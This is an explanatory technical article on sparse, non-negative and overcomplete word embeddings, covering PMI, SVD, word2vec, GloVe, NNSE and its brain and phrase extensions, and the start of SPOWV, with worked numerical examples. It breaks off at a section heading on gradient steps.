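# Sparse, overcomplete and non-negative word embeddings: how they are made and how interpretable and accurate they are

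## Word vectors and what it would take to read them

A word embedding represents each word of a vocabulary as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a program that has learned something about "awful" can apply part of it to "dreadful". Language software uses these vectors as input features for downstream tasks such as sentiment classification and question classification. The best-known embeddings, word2vec and GloVe, commonly have 300 numbers per word. Their vectors are dense, meaning that nearly all the numbers are non-zero. Dense vectors are useful, but a person can't learn anything about pears by reading any single number in the vector for "pear".

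Since about 2012, researchers have looked for ways to recode word vectors so that each number means something on its own. In the new vectors, called codes, most values are zero and the rest are usually positive. Each position in a code is a dimension, and a dimension is active for a word if its value for that word is not zero. To read a dimension, one lists the words with the highest values in it. If the list is "delhi, india, bombay, chennai, madras", the dimension is evidently about India and its cities.

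Three methods come up repeatedly. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) introduced NNSE, which derives codes from word counts. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) recoded existing dense vectors, and later papers call the result SPOWV (Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors). *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) also recoded dense vectors, using a small neural network (the name stands for SParse Interpretable Neural Embeddings).

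### From counts to vectors

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The simplest way to use it is to build a large table with a row for each word and a column for each context, and record in each cell how often the word occurred in that context. A context can be a neighbouring word, a whole document or a grammatical relation such as being the subject of "hires". Two words with similar rows are probably similar in meaning. A problem with raw counts is that frequent words have large counts in almost every context.

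Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count one would expect by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

PPMI(w, c) = max( PMI(w, c), 0 )

Here P(w, c) is the share of all counts that fall in the cell for word w and context c, P(w) is the share in the word's row, and P(c) is the share in the context's column. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) is the same quantity with negative values set to zero. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* works through an example from Wikipedia with four words, five contexts and 11,716 co-occurrences. Each cell below gives the count and then the PPMI value.

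| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 9 → 0 | 442 → 4.38 | 25 → 3.30 |
| strawberry | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 60 → 4.10 | 19 → 5.51 |
| digital | 1,670 → 0.18 | 1,683 → 0.01 | 85 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| information | 3,325 → 0.02 | 3,982 → 0.09 | 378 → 0.28 | 5 → 0 | 13 → 0 |

For "cherry" and "pie", P(w, c) is 442/11,716, or 0.0377. Their individual probabilities are 0.0415 and 0.0437, whose product is 0.0018. They therefore occur together about 21 times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 21, or roughly 4.4. "Cherry" and "computer" have a PMI of −6.7, which is replaced with zero. The usual reason for discarding negative values is that they are unreliable. Two words that each make up a millionth of a text should occur together by chance once in 10¹² pairs, and it would take an enormous corpus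 to show that they occur together less often than that. The table also shows that PMI is biased towards rare words, since "strawberry" and "sugar" have a higher value with 19 co-occurrences than "cherry" and "pie" have with 442. A common remedy is to raise the context counts to the power 0.75 before computing P(c).

A row of PPMI values is already mostly zeros and never negative, but it has a separate column for every context. If one word occurs near "car" and another near "automobile", those two contexts therefore add no overlap between their rows. Murphy and colleagues reject raw PPMI rows as a representation of meaning for this reason.

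Singular value decomposition (SVD) merges such columns. It factors the table M into three matrices, M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length one, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, measure how much of the table each direction accounts for. Keeping only the d largest singular values gives the rank-d table closest to M in squared error. The rows of U, cut to d columns and usually scaled by the singular values, serve as word vectors. This truncation puts contexts with similar columns in the same direction and removes some noise. However, each new dimension is a weighted mixture of potentially every context in the table, with both positive and negative weights.

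Word2vec learns word vectors by prediction. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced two versions, CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) then made skip-gram faster with a simplified training scheme called negative sampling. Each word has a word vector and each context a context vector. Training raises the dot product of the two vectors for every word-context pair that occurs in the text, and lowers the word's dot product with k randomly drawn contexts. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that if the vectors have enough dimensions, the optimum sets each dot product to PMI(w, c) − log k. With only a few hundred dimensions an exact fit is impossible,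 and training fits frequent pairs more accurately than rare ones. Word2vec is therefore in effect a weighted factorisation of a PMI table, though it never builds the table.

GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014, returns to counting co-occurrences explicitly over the whole corpus. It then fits word and context vectors so that their dot product, plus a constant for each word and each context, is close to the logarithm of the count. These methods are closely related. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a 2025 proof by Karkada and colleagues that models in this family learn the leading directions of one normalised co-occurrence matrix, which is approximately the PMI matrix. SPOWV and SPINE both start from published 300-dimensional vectors: GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire, and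 word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

### Why the single numbers resist reading

Subramanian and colleagues listed the top words of the three GloVe dimensions in which "internet" has its largest values, positive or negative. The lists were "thousands, residents, palestinian, police"; "intelligence, government, foreign, security"; and "nhl, writer, writers, drama, soccer". The second list does look like a topic, but it is only loosely connected with the internet, and the same dimension is also among the top three for "mathematics".

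Lists of this kind ignore the sign of a value, so they can mix words from opposite ends of a dimension and look more muddled than necessary. Separating the ends does not help much, judging by an SVD model that Murphy and colleagues examined. Its nearest neighbours for "pear" were all fruits (mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon). But the dimension with the largest weight for "pear" had "action, records, government, record, search" at the positive end and "sound, need, s, species, award" at the negative end. The model clearly encodes that a pear is a fruit, but this information is spread over several hundred dimensions, with no single dimension for fruit.

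There is a mathematical reason to expect this of word2vec and GloVe. Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, with "pear" at (4, 2) and "plum" at (3, 3). Rotating the plane by 45 degrees changes all four coordinates, moving "pear" to (1.41, 4.24) and "plum" to (0, 4.24). The distance between the words is still 1.41 and the angle between them is unchanged, so any task that relies only on distances or angles gives identical results.

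The training objectives of word2vec and GloVe do not determine a unique set of word vectors. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that word vectors and context vectors enter these objectives only through their products. One can therefore multiply all word vectors by any invertible matrix and compensate in the context vectors without changing the fit. Some of these changes stretch the space and so alter similarity scores. Rotations change only the coordinates, which are what a reader wants to interpret. *Word Embeddings* (2020) notes that the space comes out in a random orientation on every run, so studies of stability compare only quantities that rotation does not change.

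Zobnin (2017) observed this in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. He used fastText, a relative of word2vec, to train two models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings, then compared the words with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values in each dimension. The lists from the two models overlapped far more after he rotated both models to the axes given by SVD, at least for the leading dimensions.

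Some researchers try to make word vectors readable by rotation alone. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes work by Park and colleagues, who rotate the space until each row or column has only a few large values, with no loss of information. Zobnin's algebra suggests a limit to this approach. He scored a dimension highly if similar words have similar values in it, and proved that the total score over all dimensions is the same for every rotation. By that measure, a rotation can make some dimensions more readable only by making others less so. However, Zobnin devised the measure himself and did not check it against human judgement.

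To read the vectors, we need a further criterion for the numbers that makes one set of axes better than another, such as a preference for zeros. In the toy example, the absolute values of the four coordinates sum to 12 before the turn and to about 9.9 after it, so a method that penalises this sum would choose the second orientation, in which "plum" has a zero.

### Sparse, non-negative, overcomplete

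Codes can have any of these three properties without the others. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the codes of a vocabulary. The code (0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 1) has four zeros out of six, so a vocabulary of such codes would have a sparsity of 67%. The methods with readable dimensions mostly reach 90% or more. A non-negative code has no values below zero, unlike the code above, which contains −2. The code (0.3, 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.4) is non-negative, but it has no zeros, so it is not sparse. Each dimension of a non-negative code can only add to the description of a word, not cancel what another dimension has contributed, and the dimension's top words are all at its positive end.

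A code is overcomplete if it has more dimensions than the vector it was made from. For example, if a method turns the three-number vector (0.5, −0.2, 0.9) into (0, 0, 1.1, 0, 0.4, 0), the result is overcomplete. The same six numbers would not be overcomplete if the input had 2,000 dimensions.

The case for such codes comes largely from psychology, and Murphy and colleagues make it most fully. Part of their evidence comes from feature norming studies, in which participants list the properties of a word. The pooled answers typically come to about 10 to 20 properties for a concrete concept, far fewer than the properties that exist. The properties also differ between domains: animals have limbs, and vehicles have wheels. Very few features are useful in every domain, so a single compact set is unlikely to cover an adult vocabulary. Storing what a thing lacks, such as the fact that dogs have no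 wheels, would also be wasteful. Subramanian and colleagues make the same point about Pittsburgh, which people might describe by its bridges and erratic weather, but hardly by the absence of the Statue of Liberty. A plausible mental description would therefore draw on a large stock of features, use few of them for any one word, and record only what is present. The corresponding word vectors would have many dimensions and be sparse and non-negative.

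Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. The norming studies provide the figure of 10 to 20 properties and show the limited overlap between domains. Murphy and colleagues argue that listing negative properties would be uneconomical, but they give no count of how often people do it. The argument applies only to how people describe concrete things when asked, so it does not cover words like "however" or "justice". It also does not guarantee that a sparse, non-negative summary of text statistics will recover the properties people would list. Words occur together for many reasons, and a shared topic is at least as common a reason as a shared property. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot reproduce the norming exercise. With 1,000 dimensions, it has about 51 active per word, well above the human range.

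Levy and Goldberg give evidence both for and against discarding negative values. People easily associate "snow" with "Canada" but struggle to name things that do not go with Canada, which fits the psychological argument. In grammar, however, absences are informative. Verbs can be recognised partly because they hardly ever follow "the" or "a", and a representation without negative associations loses some of this information.

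Psychology also gives no reason for overcompleteness in the strict sense, which means having more dimensions than the input. It favours using many features, but an embedding with 1,000 dimensions is overcomplete only if the input vectors had fewer, such as 300 rather than 2,000.

### Rebuilding a vector from parts

Most methods that produce sparse codes do so by reconstruction. They learn a dictionary of basis vectors, called atoms, each with as many dimensions as the input vector. A word's code holds one weight per atom, and the weighted sum of the atoms should be close to the word's input vector. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two, ‖x − Da‖², where x is the input vector, a is the code, and D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms.

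The input (2, 3) can be coded in many ways with a dictionary of three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The code (0, 0, 2.5) uses one atom and yields (2.5, 2.5), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The codes (0, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 0) both rebuild the input exactly but need two active dimensions. There are infinitely many other exact codes, because there are three weights to choose and only two numbers to match. An overcomplete dictionary always leaves such a choice, and the method usually makes it by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty favours (0, 1, 2), with a sum of 3, over (2, 3, 0), with a sum of 5. A strong enough penalty would favour the one-atom code despite its error, and all of these methods involve the same trade-off between low error and high sparsity.

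The atoms are usually no easier to read than the dense vectors they reconstruct. Readers still have to interpret each dimension from its top words, which raises the problem of deciding whether a list of words makes sense.

### The word intrusion test

A researcher who wants to find a theme in five words usually can. Chang and colleagues devised the word intrusion test in 2009, for topic models, to test such impressions blind. The experimenter takes the top words of a dimension, adds one word that does not belong, shuffles them, and asks people to pick out the intruder. For one of their dimensions, Murphy and colleagues give the example of bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly and toilet, where the intruder is "quickly". If the top words had nothing in common, people could only guess.

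The intruder comes from the bottom half of the dimension under test, but it must rank in the top tenth of some other dimension, which excludes words that have no strong value anywhere. Three people usually judge each set, and the majority answer counts. Intrusion precision is the share of tested dimensions for which that answer is right.

Murphy and colleagues showed five top words and an intruder, so guessing succeeds one time in six, or about 17%. Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues showed four top words and an intruder, which raises the chance level to one in five, or 20%. A precision of 25% is therefore poor under either design, and slightly worse under the second. The example also shows how an item can be too easy. "Quickly" is an adverb among nouns, so a judge could spot it without noticing that the other words concern a house. The test also covers only the few highest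 words of a dimension and none of the hundreds of others that may be active there.

### Which methods have which property

The names of the methods are a poor guide to their properties. NNSE permits overcomplete codes, but Murphy and colleagues (2012) ran it with at most 1,000 dimensions on inputs of 2,000, so their codes were not overcomplete. The main variant of SPOWV allows negative values. Subramanian and colleagues describe the method as non-negative, but that is true only of the variant that Faruqui and colleagues used as a step towards binary codes. Word2Sense (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) infers word senses from co-occurrence counts. It has thousands of dimensions, but its input rows are far longer, so it is not overcomplete.

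| Vectors | Sparse | Non-negative | Overcomplete | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI rows | yes | yes | no | one per context |
| SVD | no | no | no | typically a few hundred |
| word2vec, GloVe | no | no | no | commonly 300 |
| NNSE, as run in 2012 | yes | yes | no | 50 to 1,000, from 2,000 |
| SPOWV, main variant | yes | no | yes | 3,000, from 300 |
| SPOWV, binary variant | yes | yes | yes | 3,000, from 300 |
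| SPINE | yes | yes | yes | 1,000, from 300 |
| Word2Sense | yes | yes | no | about 2,250, from counts over 255,434 words |

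## Factorising co-occurrence counts: non-negative sparse embedding

Murphy and colleagues derived NNSE's codes from word counts by first compressing the counts into a dense matrix and then factorising that matrix into codes and atoms.

### From a web corpus to 2,000 input dimensions

Murphy and colleagues took their text from ClueWeb09, a large collection of web pages. Their vocabulary was the 40,000 most frequent word forms in the American National Corpus, which make up 97% of that corpus. They counted two kinds of context.

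For the first kind, they ran a parser, a program that labels grammatical relations, over 16 billion words. Each relation and the word at its other end count as one context. For example, the contexts of "coach" might include "successful" as its adjective and "fires" as a verb that takes it as an object. The parser gets about 85% of these relations right. For the second kind, they recorded which of 10 million web documents each word occurred in. They discarded dependency counts below 20 and document counts of 1, then converted both tables to PPMI. The cut-offs limit the effect of PMI's bias towards rare words.

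Finally, they reduced each table to 1,000 dimensions with SVD and placed the two results side by side, giving 2,000 numbers for each of 35,560 words. NNSE could in principle run on the counts, but the SVD version is less noisy and needs far less computation. Unlike the PPMI tables, the SVD version also has negative values, which affects the design of the method.

### From non-negative matrix factorisation to NNSE

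Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative data as the product of two smaller non-negative tables, one of atoms and one of weights. Since nothing can be subtracted, the atoms tend to be parts of the things described. Lee and Seung applied NMF to photographs of faces and obtained atoms that looked like noses, lips and eyes.

Non-negativity doesn't always produce the parts one wants, as Hoyer showed in *Non-Negative Sparse Coding*. He built images of 3 × 3 pixels by adding up ten patterns: the six possible single bars (three horizontal, three vertical) and the four possible double bars. NMF with six atoms found only the single bars. Atoms for the double bars could not reduce the error further, because each double bar is the sum of two single bars. With ten atoms, NMF did not even recover all the single bars. Hoyer then added a penalty on the sum of the weights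 and called the method non-negative sparse coding. It found all ten patterns, because using one double-bar atom adds less to the penalty than using two single-bar atoms. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, Hoyer (2004) again found that NMF does not always yield parts and that explicitly requiring sparsity improves the results.

NNSE is a variant of non-negative sparse coding. In the notation of the previous section, it looks for the dictionary D and the codes a that minimise

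Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ )

subject to aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every word i and dimension j, and ‖dⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for every atom dⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty that favours small, sparse codes. Murphy and colleagues set λ, the penalty per unit of weight, to 0.05 throughout. The length of the atoms is limited because, as Hoyer describes, one could otherwise double every atom and halve every weight, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would make the penalty negligible without setting any weight to zero.

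Unlike Hoyer's method, which requires both weights and atoms to be non-negative, NNSE allows atoms to have negative values. Murphy and colleagues mention this difference without explaining it, but it is necessary because their SVD input contains negative values, which non-negative atoms and weights could not reproduce.

NNSE allows negative entries in its atoms, which somewhat weakens the argument that its features combine like parts of a whole. Hoyer objected to ordinary sparse coding because its features can cancel each other out, which parts of a whole do not do. In NNSE, a positive entry in one atom can still cancel a negative entry in another. However, people read the codes, not the atoms, and the codes are non-negative, so they still list only the features a word has.

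### How the penalty produces zeros

Suppose there are two atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a word has the input vector (0.80, 0.01). The code (0.80, 0.01) rebuilds it exactly, at a penalty of 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0405. We can check whether another code has a lower total of error and penalty by treating the two weights separately, because the atoms are perpendicular.

The first weight, a, adds (0.80 − a)² + 0.05a to the loss. The slope of this expression, −2(0.80 − a) + 0.05, is zero at a = 0.80 − 0.025 = 0.775. The same calculation for the second weight gives 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015. Negative weights are not allowed, so the best value is 0. Keeping the weight at 0.01 would add 0.0005 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.0001 to the error. The best code is therefore (0.775, 0), with a total loss of about 0.0395.

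With perpendicular atoms of length one, the penalty thus reduces each weight by λ/2, or to zero if the weight was smaller than λ/2. A penalty on the squares of the weights would only shrink the second weight from 0.01 to about 0.0095, and the code would have no zeros.

The ban on negative weights also produces zeros. If the input were (0.80, −0.50), the second weight would again be 0, with an error of 0.25. To represent such words well, the dictionary would need another atom in the opposite direction, such as (0, −1). SVD can therefore store a contrast as the two ends of one dimension, while NNSE needs two dimensions, each with its own list of top words.

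Atoms in a real dictionary overlap. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) gives the general condition for a zero weight. An atom stays inactive if its dot product with the remainder, the part of the input that the current code leaves unexplained, is no greater than the threshold. For example, if the second atom is changed to (0.6, 0.8) and the input is still (0.80, 0.01), their dot product is 0.488, so the two are fairly similar. But once the first atom has its weight of 0.775, the remainder is only (0.025, 0.01). Its dot product with the second atom is 0.023, just under the threshold of 0.025, so the second weight is zero. A word can therefore have a zero weight on a dimension it is related to, because another dimension may already account for the connection.

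The NNSE objective, as printed in the paper and shown above, gives a threshold of λ/2, but Murphy and colleagues ran it with SPAMS, a software package from Inria. The SPAMS documentation puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which raises the threshold to λ. The published codes therefore probably reflect a threshold of 0.05, not 0.025, which matters to anyone reproducing NNSE.

The value 0.05 also may not suit other vectors, because doubling every number in the input has the same effect on sparsity as halving λ. Even for a fixed input, as Mairal and colleagues note, no formula gives the number of active dimensions from λ, so one has to try several values and count.

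### Learning codes and atoms in turn

The example took the atoms as given, but NNSE has to learn them together with the codes, which is much harder. When the dictionary is fixed, the objective is convex in the codes, so any local minimum is also a global minimum and a standard solver will find it. The objective is also convex in the dictionary when the codes are fixed. It is not convex in both together, because it contains their product.

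A small example shows why the objective is not convex. Two words have the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the atoms are the same two vectors. Each word uses its own atom with weight 1, so the error is zero. Swapping the atoms, along with their weights, gives a second solution that is just as good. If the objective were convex, the point halfway between these solutions would be at least as good. But at that point both atoms are (0.5, 0.5) and every weight is 0.5, so both words are reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.5 each and no reduction in the penalty.

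NNSE uses the algorithm of Mairal and colleagues, which alternates between the two easier problems. It is an online algorithm, meaning that it updates the dictionary after each word or small batch of words instead of going through the whole vocabulary first:

1. Start with a rough dictionary, such as the input vectors of randomly chosen words.
2. Draw a word and find its best code with the current dictionary held fixed.
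3. Add the result to two running totals. One records how strongly each pair of atoms has been active together, and the other records which inputs each atom has helped to rebuild.
4. Hold the codes fixed and adjust the atoms one at a time to reduce the error over all words seen so far. If an atom becomes longer than 1, scale it back to length 1.
5. Return to step 2 with another word, going through the vocabulary as often as necessary.

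For step 2, Mairal and colleagues use a solver called LARS, which can enforce non-negative weights. They found that simpler methods slow down when atoms are highly correlated, as learned atoms usually are. Step 4 has no learning rate to tune. If an atom is hardly ever used, a common remedy is to replace it with a random input vector.

The algorithm does not recompute old codes when the dictionary changes. Their slightly outdated contributions stay in the running totals, but Mairal and colleagues prove that the resulting discrepancy disappears in the long run. With 1,000 atoms and 2,000 input dimensions, the totals hold 3 million numbers, whereas a full table of codes for 35,560 words has about 36 million cells. SPAMS returns only the dictionary, so a final pass must code every word with the finished atoms. NNSE corresponds to turning on SPAMS's positivity option for the codes only, while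 Hoyer's version corresponds to turning it on for both the codes and the dictionary.

The proof guarantees a stationary point, where no small adjustment leads to an immediate improvement, but not the best possible solution. Mairal and colleagues point out that no known algorithm can guarantee the best solution, and that stationary points have been good enough in practice, for instance in restoring images. NNSE therefore fixes only part of the problem of arbitrary axes. Its penalty removes the freedom to rotate the space, but the order of the dimensions is still arbitrary, and a different starting dictionary may produce somewhat different dimensions.

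Researchers now apply closely related factorisations to activations, the internal values that a language model computes as it processes text. One of these, *semi-NMF*, has non-negative codes and unrestricted atoms. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the atoms are unrestricted because activations, like the input to NNSE, can be negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Their atoms steered the models' output towards a chosen concept better than those of sparse autoencoders, neural networks trained to rebuild their input from a sparse code. However, they imposed sparsity on the atoms rather than the codes. *DUNE* (2026) adds a penalty on the codes, which makes the method more like NNSE, and uses the result as a baseline alongside sparse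 autoencoders. Its implementation keeps all codes in memory, which limited the fit to 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a limit that the online algorithm avoids.

### How sparse the codes are

Murphy and colleagues report the sparsity of NNSE at three sizes. The last row below is recalculated from the number of active dimensions per word.

| | 50 dimensions | 300 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
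|---|---|---|---|
| Active dimensions per word | 9.0 | 28.8 | 51.1 |
| Words per dimension | 6,422 | 3,419 | 1,818 |
| Zeros, as printed | 81.94% | 90.39% | 99.95% |
| Zeros, recalculated | 82.0% | 90.4% | 94.9% |

The printed figure of 99.95% zeros for 1,000 dimensions must be a mistake. If words have an average of 51.1 active values out of 1,000, then 5.1% of values are active and 94.9% are zeros. The average of 1,818 words per dimension is also 5.1% of the 35,560-word vocabulary. With 99.95% zeros, words would average only half an active dimension each, so at least half the vocabulary would have none. Comparisons with later methods should use 94.9%.

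As the number of dimensions grows, each word uses a smaller percentage of them but a larger number, so its description gets longer. The dimensions also become more specific. Murphy and colleagues suggest that with only 50 dimensions, each has to cover several concepts. Even with 1,000, the average dimension is active for 1,818 words, so a list of its top five or ten shows only a very small fraction of them.

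### Reading "motorbike" and "pear"

These are the five largest weights that Murphy and colleagues give for two words, with some of the top words of each dimension.

| Word | Weight | Top words of the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| motorbike | 0.69 | bike, mtb, bikes, harley, motorcycle |
| | 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak, skateboard |
| | 0.15 | sedan, dealership, dealerships, dealer, convertible |
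| | 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer, attorneys, lawyers |
| | 0.08 | earnhardt, speedway, irl, indy, racing |
| pear | 0.84 | raspberry, peach, pear, mango, melon |
| | 0.25 | peaches, apricots, pears, cherries, blueberries |
| | 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce, pine, elm |
| | 0.08 | kreme, pillsbury, falafel, brownie, pretzel |
| | 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes, tacos, wedges |

The code for "pear" is clearly better than the SVD vector, whose largest dimension had "action, records, government" at one end. Its largest weight is on a dimension for fruit. The second dimension is also about fruit, but its top words are plurals. NNSE has split one concept into two dimensions, probably because singular and plural nouns occur in different grammatical contexts. The code also has a smaller weight on a dimension for trees.

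"Motorbike" is a mixture of bicycles and motorcycles, leisure vehicles, car sales, injury lawyers and motor racing. Each list makes sense, but most are topics that come up on web pages about motorbikes, and none is a property such as having two wheels or an engine. For comparison, Murphy and colleagues quote the output of Strudel, a system that extracts properties directly from text. Its list for "motorbike" includes "rider", "sidecar" and "helmet", which is closer to what people would say if asked. However, Strudel does not merge synonyms, so it lists "vehicle" and "car" separately.

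The weights fall off quickly, but words have 51 active dimensions on average, so most of a typical word's active dimensions are outside the top five. These two words are also examples chosen for the paper. In intrusion tests on a larger sample, people found NNSE's dimensions far more coherent than SVD's.

### Adding brain recordings

NNSE is easy to extend, because one can add further terms to the objective that the same codes must satisfy. Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, used this to combine text with recordings of brain activity. Their model, JNNSE (Joint Non-Negative Sparse Embedding), adds the term

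Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − D⁽ᵇ⁾aᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the brain recording for word i and D⁽ᵇ⁾ is a second dictionary, whose atoms are patterns of brain activity. The sum covers only the words with recordings. For these words, one code has to rebuild both the text vector and the recording. The other words have only text, but the recordings can still influence their codes through the shared dimensions.

The recordings covered 60 concrete nouns from a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. Nine people saw the nouns during fMRI, which measures blood oxygen, and nine others saw them during MEG, which measures magnetic fields. Each model used one person's data. With λ at 0.05, the text-only model gave four of the nouns all-zero codes, so Fyshe and colleagues lowered λ to 0.025.

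They tested the codes on people whose data had not gone into the model. They predicted the codes of two words from each person's brain activity, then checked whether the predictions matched the right words. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On fMRI data, the joint model was on average 6% better than the best text-only NNSE model, and codes learned from MEG did as well as those learned from fMRI. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely picked up quirks of one brain or one machine. The joint codes also agreed better with people's answers to 218 questions about the nouns, such as "Is it alive?".

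Fyshe and colleagues ran two more tests on words with part of their data missing. When they used recordings for only 30 of the nouns, brain prediction for the other 30 was still 7% better than with text alone. In the second test, they removed the text vectors of 30 nouns and predicted them from brain data. The joint model scored 67.4, and a model that learned its codes from brain data alone scored 62.4, on a scale where 100 means the right vector always ranks first and guessing gives about 50.

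Because the dimensions are readable, researchers can also look up the brain pattern that goes with each. For one person, the pattern for the dimension "ankle, elbow, knee" lay in areas already associated with body parts. But these maps are only illustrations, and all the evidence comes from 60 concrete nouns. The joint codes may also be less sparse than those of NNSE. Fyshe and colleagues report that with 1,000 dimensions, more than about 25% of the values in every dimension were non-zero. If this figure covers the whole vocabulary, the average word has over 250 active dimensions.

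### Adding phrases

A second extension concerns phrases such as "military aid". Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues (2015), in *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space*, treated adjective-noun phrases as extra vocabulary items with their own text vectors. Their model, CNNSE (Compositional Non-Negative Sparse Embedding), pushes the code of each phrase towards the average of the codes of its two words. It adds the term

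(λ_c / 2) Σₚ ‖aₚ − ½(aᵢ + aⱼ)‖²

where phrase p consists of words i and j, and λ_c, set to 0.5, controls how much this matters. The codes now depend on one another, so the algorithm can no longer compute them one word at a time. Fyshe and colleagues replaced that step with a method called ADMM, which handles the error, the penalty and the phrase term separately and then brings the results into agreement.

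They trained on two-thirds of about 14,000 phrases. For each held-out phrase, they averaged the codes of its words, converted the result back into a text vector and ranked about 4,600 phrases by closeness to that vector. They compared CNNSE with weighted sums of SVD vectors and of NNSE codes, and with *lexfunc*, which learns a separate matrix for each adjective. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of how similar two phrases are.

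| Method | Correct phrase ranked first | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSE | 26% | 0.59 |
| Weighted sum of SVD vectors | 20% | 0.54 |
| Lexfunc | 20% | 0.13 |
| Weighted sum of NNSE codes | 16% | 0.45 |

Ordinary NNSE codes did worse than SVD vectors here, so adding sparse word codes does not automatically represent phrases well. CNNSE's gain comes from including the phrases in training. This did not make the dimensions harder to interpret, since people spotted intruders about as often as with NNSE. Among phrases on which most judges agreed, they preferred CNNSE's top dimension in 54.5% of cases and NNSE's in 29.5%. But the held-out phrases shared many words with the training phrases, so the results may not extend to new words.

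Readable dimensions also help explain the model's errors. People rated "large number" and "great majority" as very similar, at 5.61 out of 7, but the two phrases share none of their ten largest dimensions. The largest dimension for "great majority" is about elections ("candidacy, candidate, caucus"), and the second largest for "large number" is about personal details ("first name, address, complete address"). The codes keep the different senses of "majority" and "number" in separate dimensions, but averaging carries all the senses into the phrase, including the ones that don't fit.

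## Sparse coding of ready-made GloVe and word2vec vectors

In SPOWV, Faruqui and colleagues apply sparse coding to ready-made word vectors, so the only input is a text file with a word and its vector on each line. Faruqui's *Sparse Coding* software reads this file and writes a second one with the sparse codes. NNSE, by contrast, needs a large corpus, a parser and two tables of counts before the factorisation can begin.

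The method therefore works with any embedding. Faruqui and colleagues tried it on GloVe, the skip-gram version of word2vec, 50-number vectors from a neural network that also used whole documents, and 48-number vectors derived from translated text. The drawback is that the codes can't contain any information the dense vectors have lost. For example, if an embedding has blended two meanings of "bank" into one vector, sparse coding can use only that blended vector.

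### The objective

The main variant, which Faruqui and colleagues call method A, looks for the dictionary D and the codes a that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ| ) + τ‖D‖²

where ‖D‖² is the sum of the squares of all numbers in the dictionary. The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, as in NNSE. The penalty now applies to absolute values, because method A allows negative weights. A word can use an atom forwards or backwards, so each dimension has a positive and a negative end, like a dimension of SVD.

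The user has to choose λ, τ and the length of the code, K. For 300-number GloVe vectors, Faruqui and colleagues set K to 3,000, λ to 1.0 and τ to 0.00001, which gave codes with 91% zeros. The share of zeros is high because the codes are long. Each word still has about 270 active dimensions, nearly as many as the 300 numbers in its dense vector and far more than the 51 or so in an NNSE code.

The third term has the same purpose as NNSE's limit on atom length, but at τ = 0.00001 it only weakly discourages long atoms. Lengthening an atom from 1 to 10 adds only about 0.001 to the third term, while a weight of 0.5 on that atom can fall to 0.05, which lowers the penalty on the weights by 0.45 at λ = 1.

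Faruqui and colleagues chose τ so that the atoms for GloVe were close to length 1. In *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling*, Berend (2017) ran the SPOWV objective on other vectors with the same τ and often got atoms that were orders of magnitude longer than 1. The longer atoms were also active for more words, as one would expect if using them incurs a smaller penalty. Unequal atom lengths distort comparisons between dimensions, but not the ranking of words within a dimension. Multiplying each weight by the length of its atom corrects for this when listing a word's most important dimensions. Another remedy, which Berend suggests, is to raise τ.

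The codes that minimize the objective do not depend on the arbitrary orientation that a training run gives GloVe or word2vec vectors. If one rotates all the input vectors and all the atoms together and keeps the codes fixed, the reconstruction error and both penalties stay the same.

### Why gradient steps miss zero

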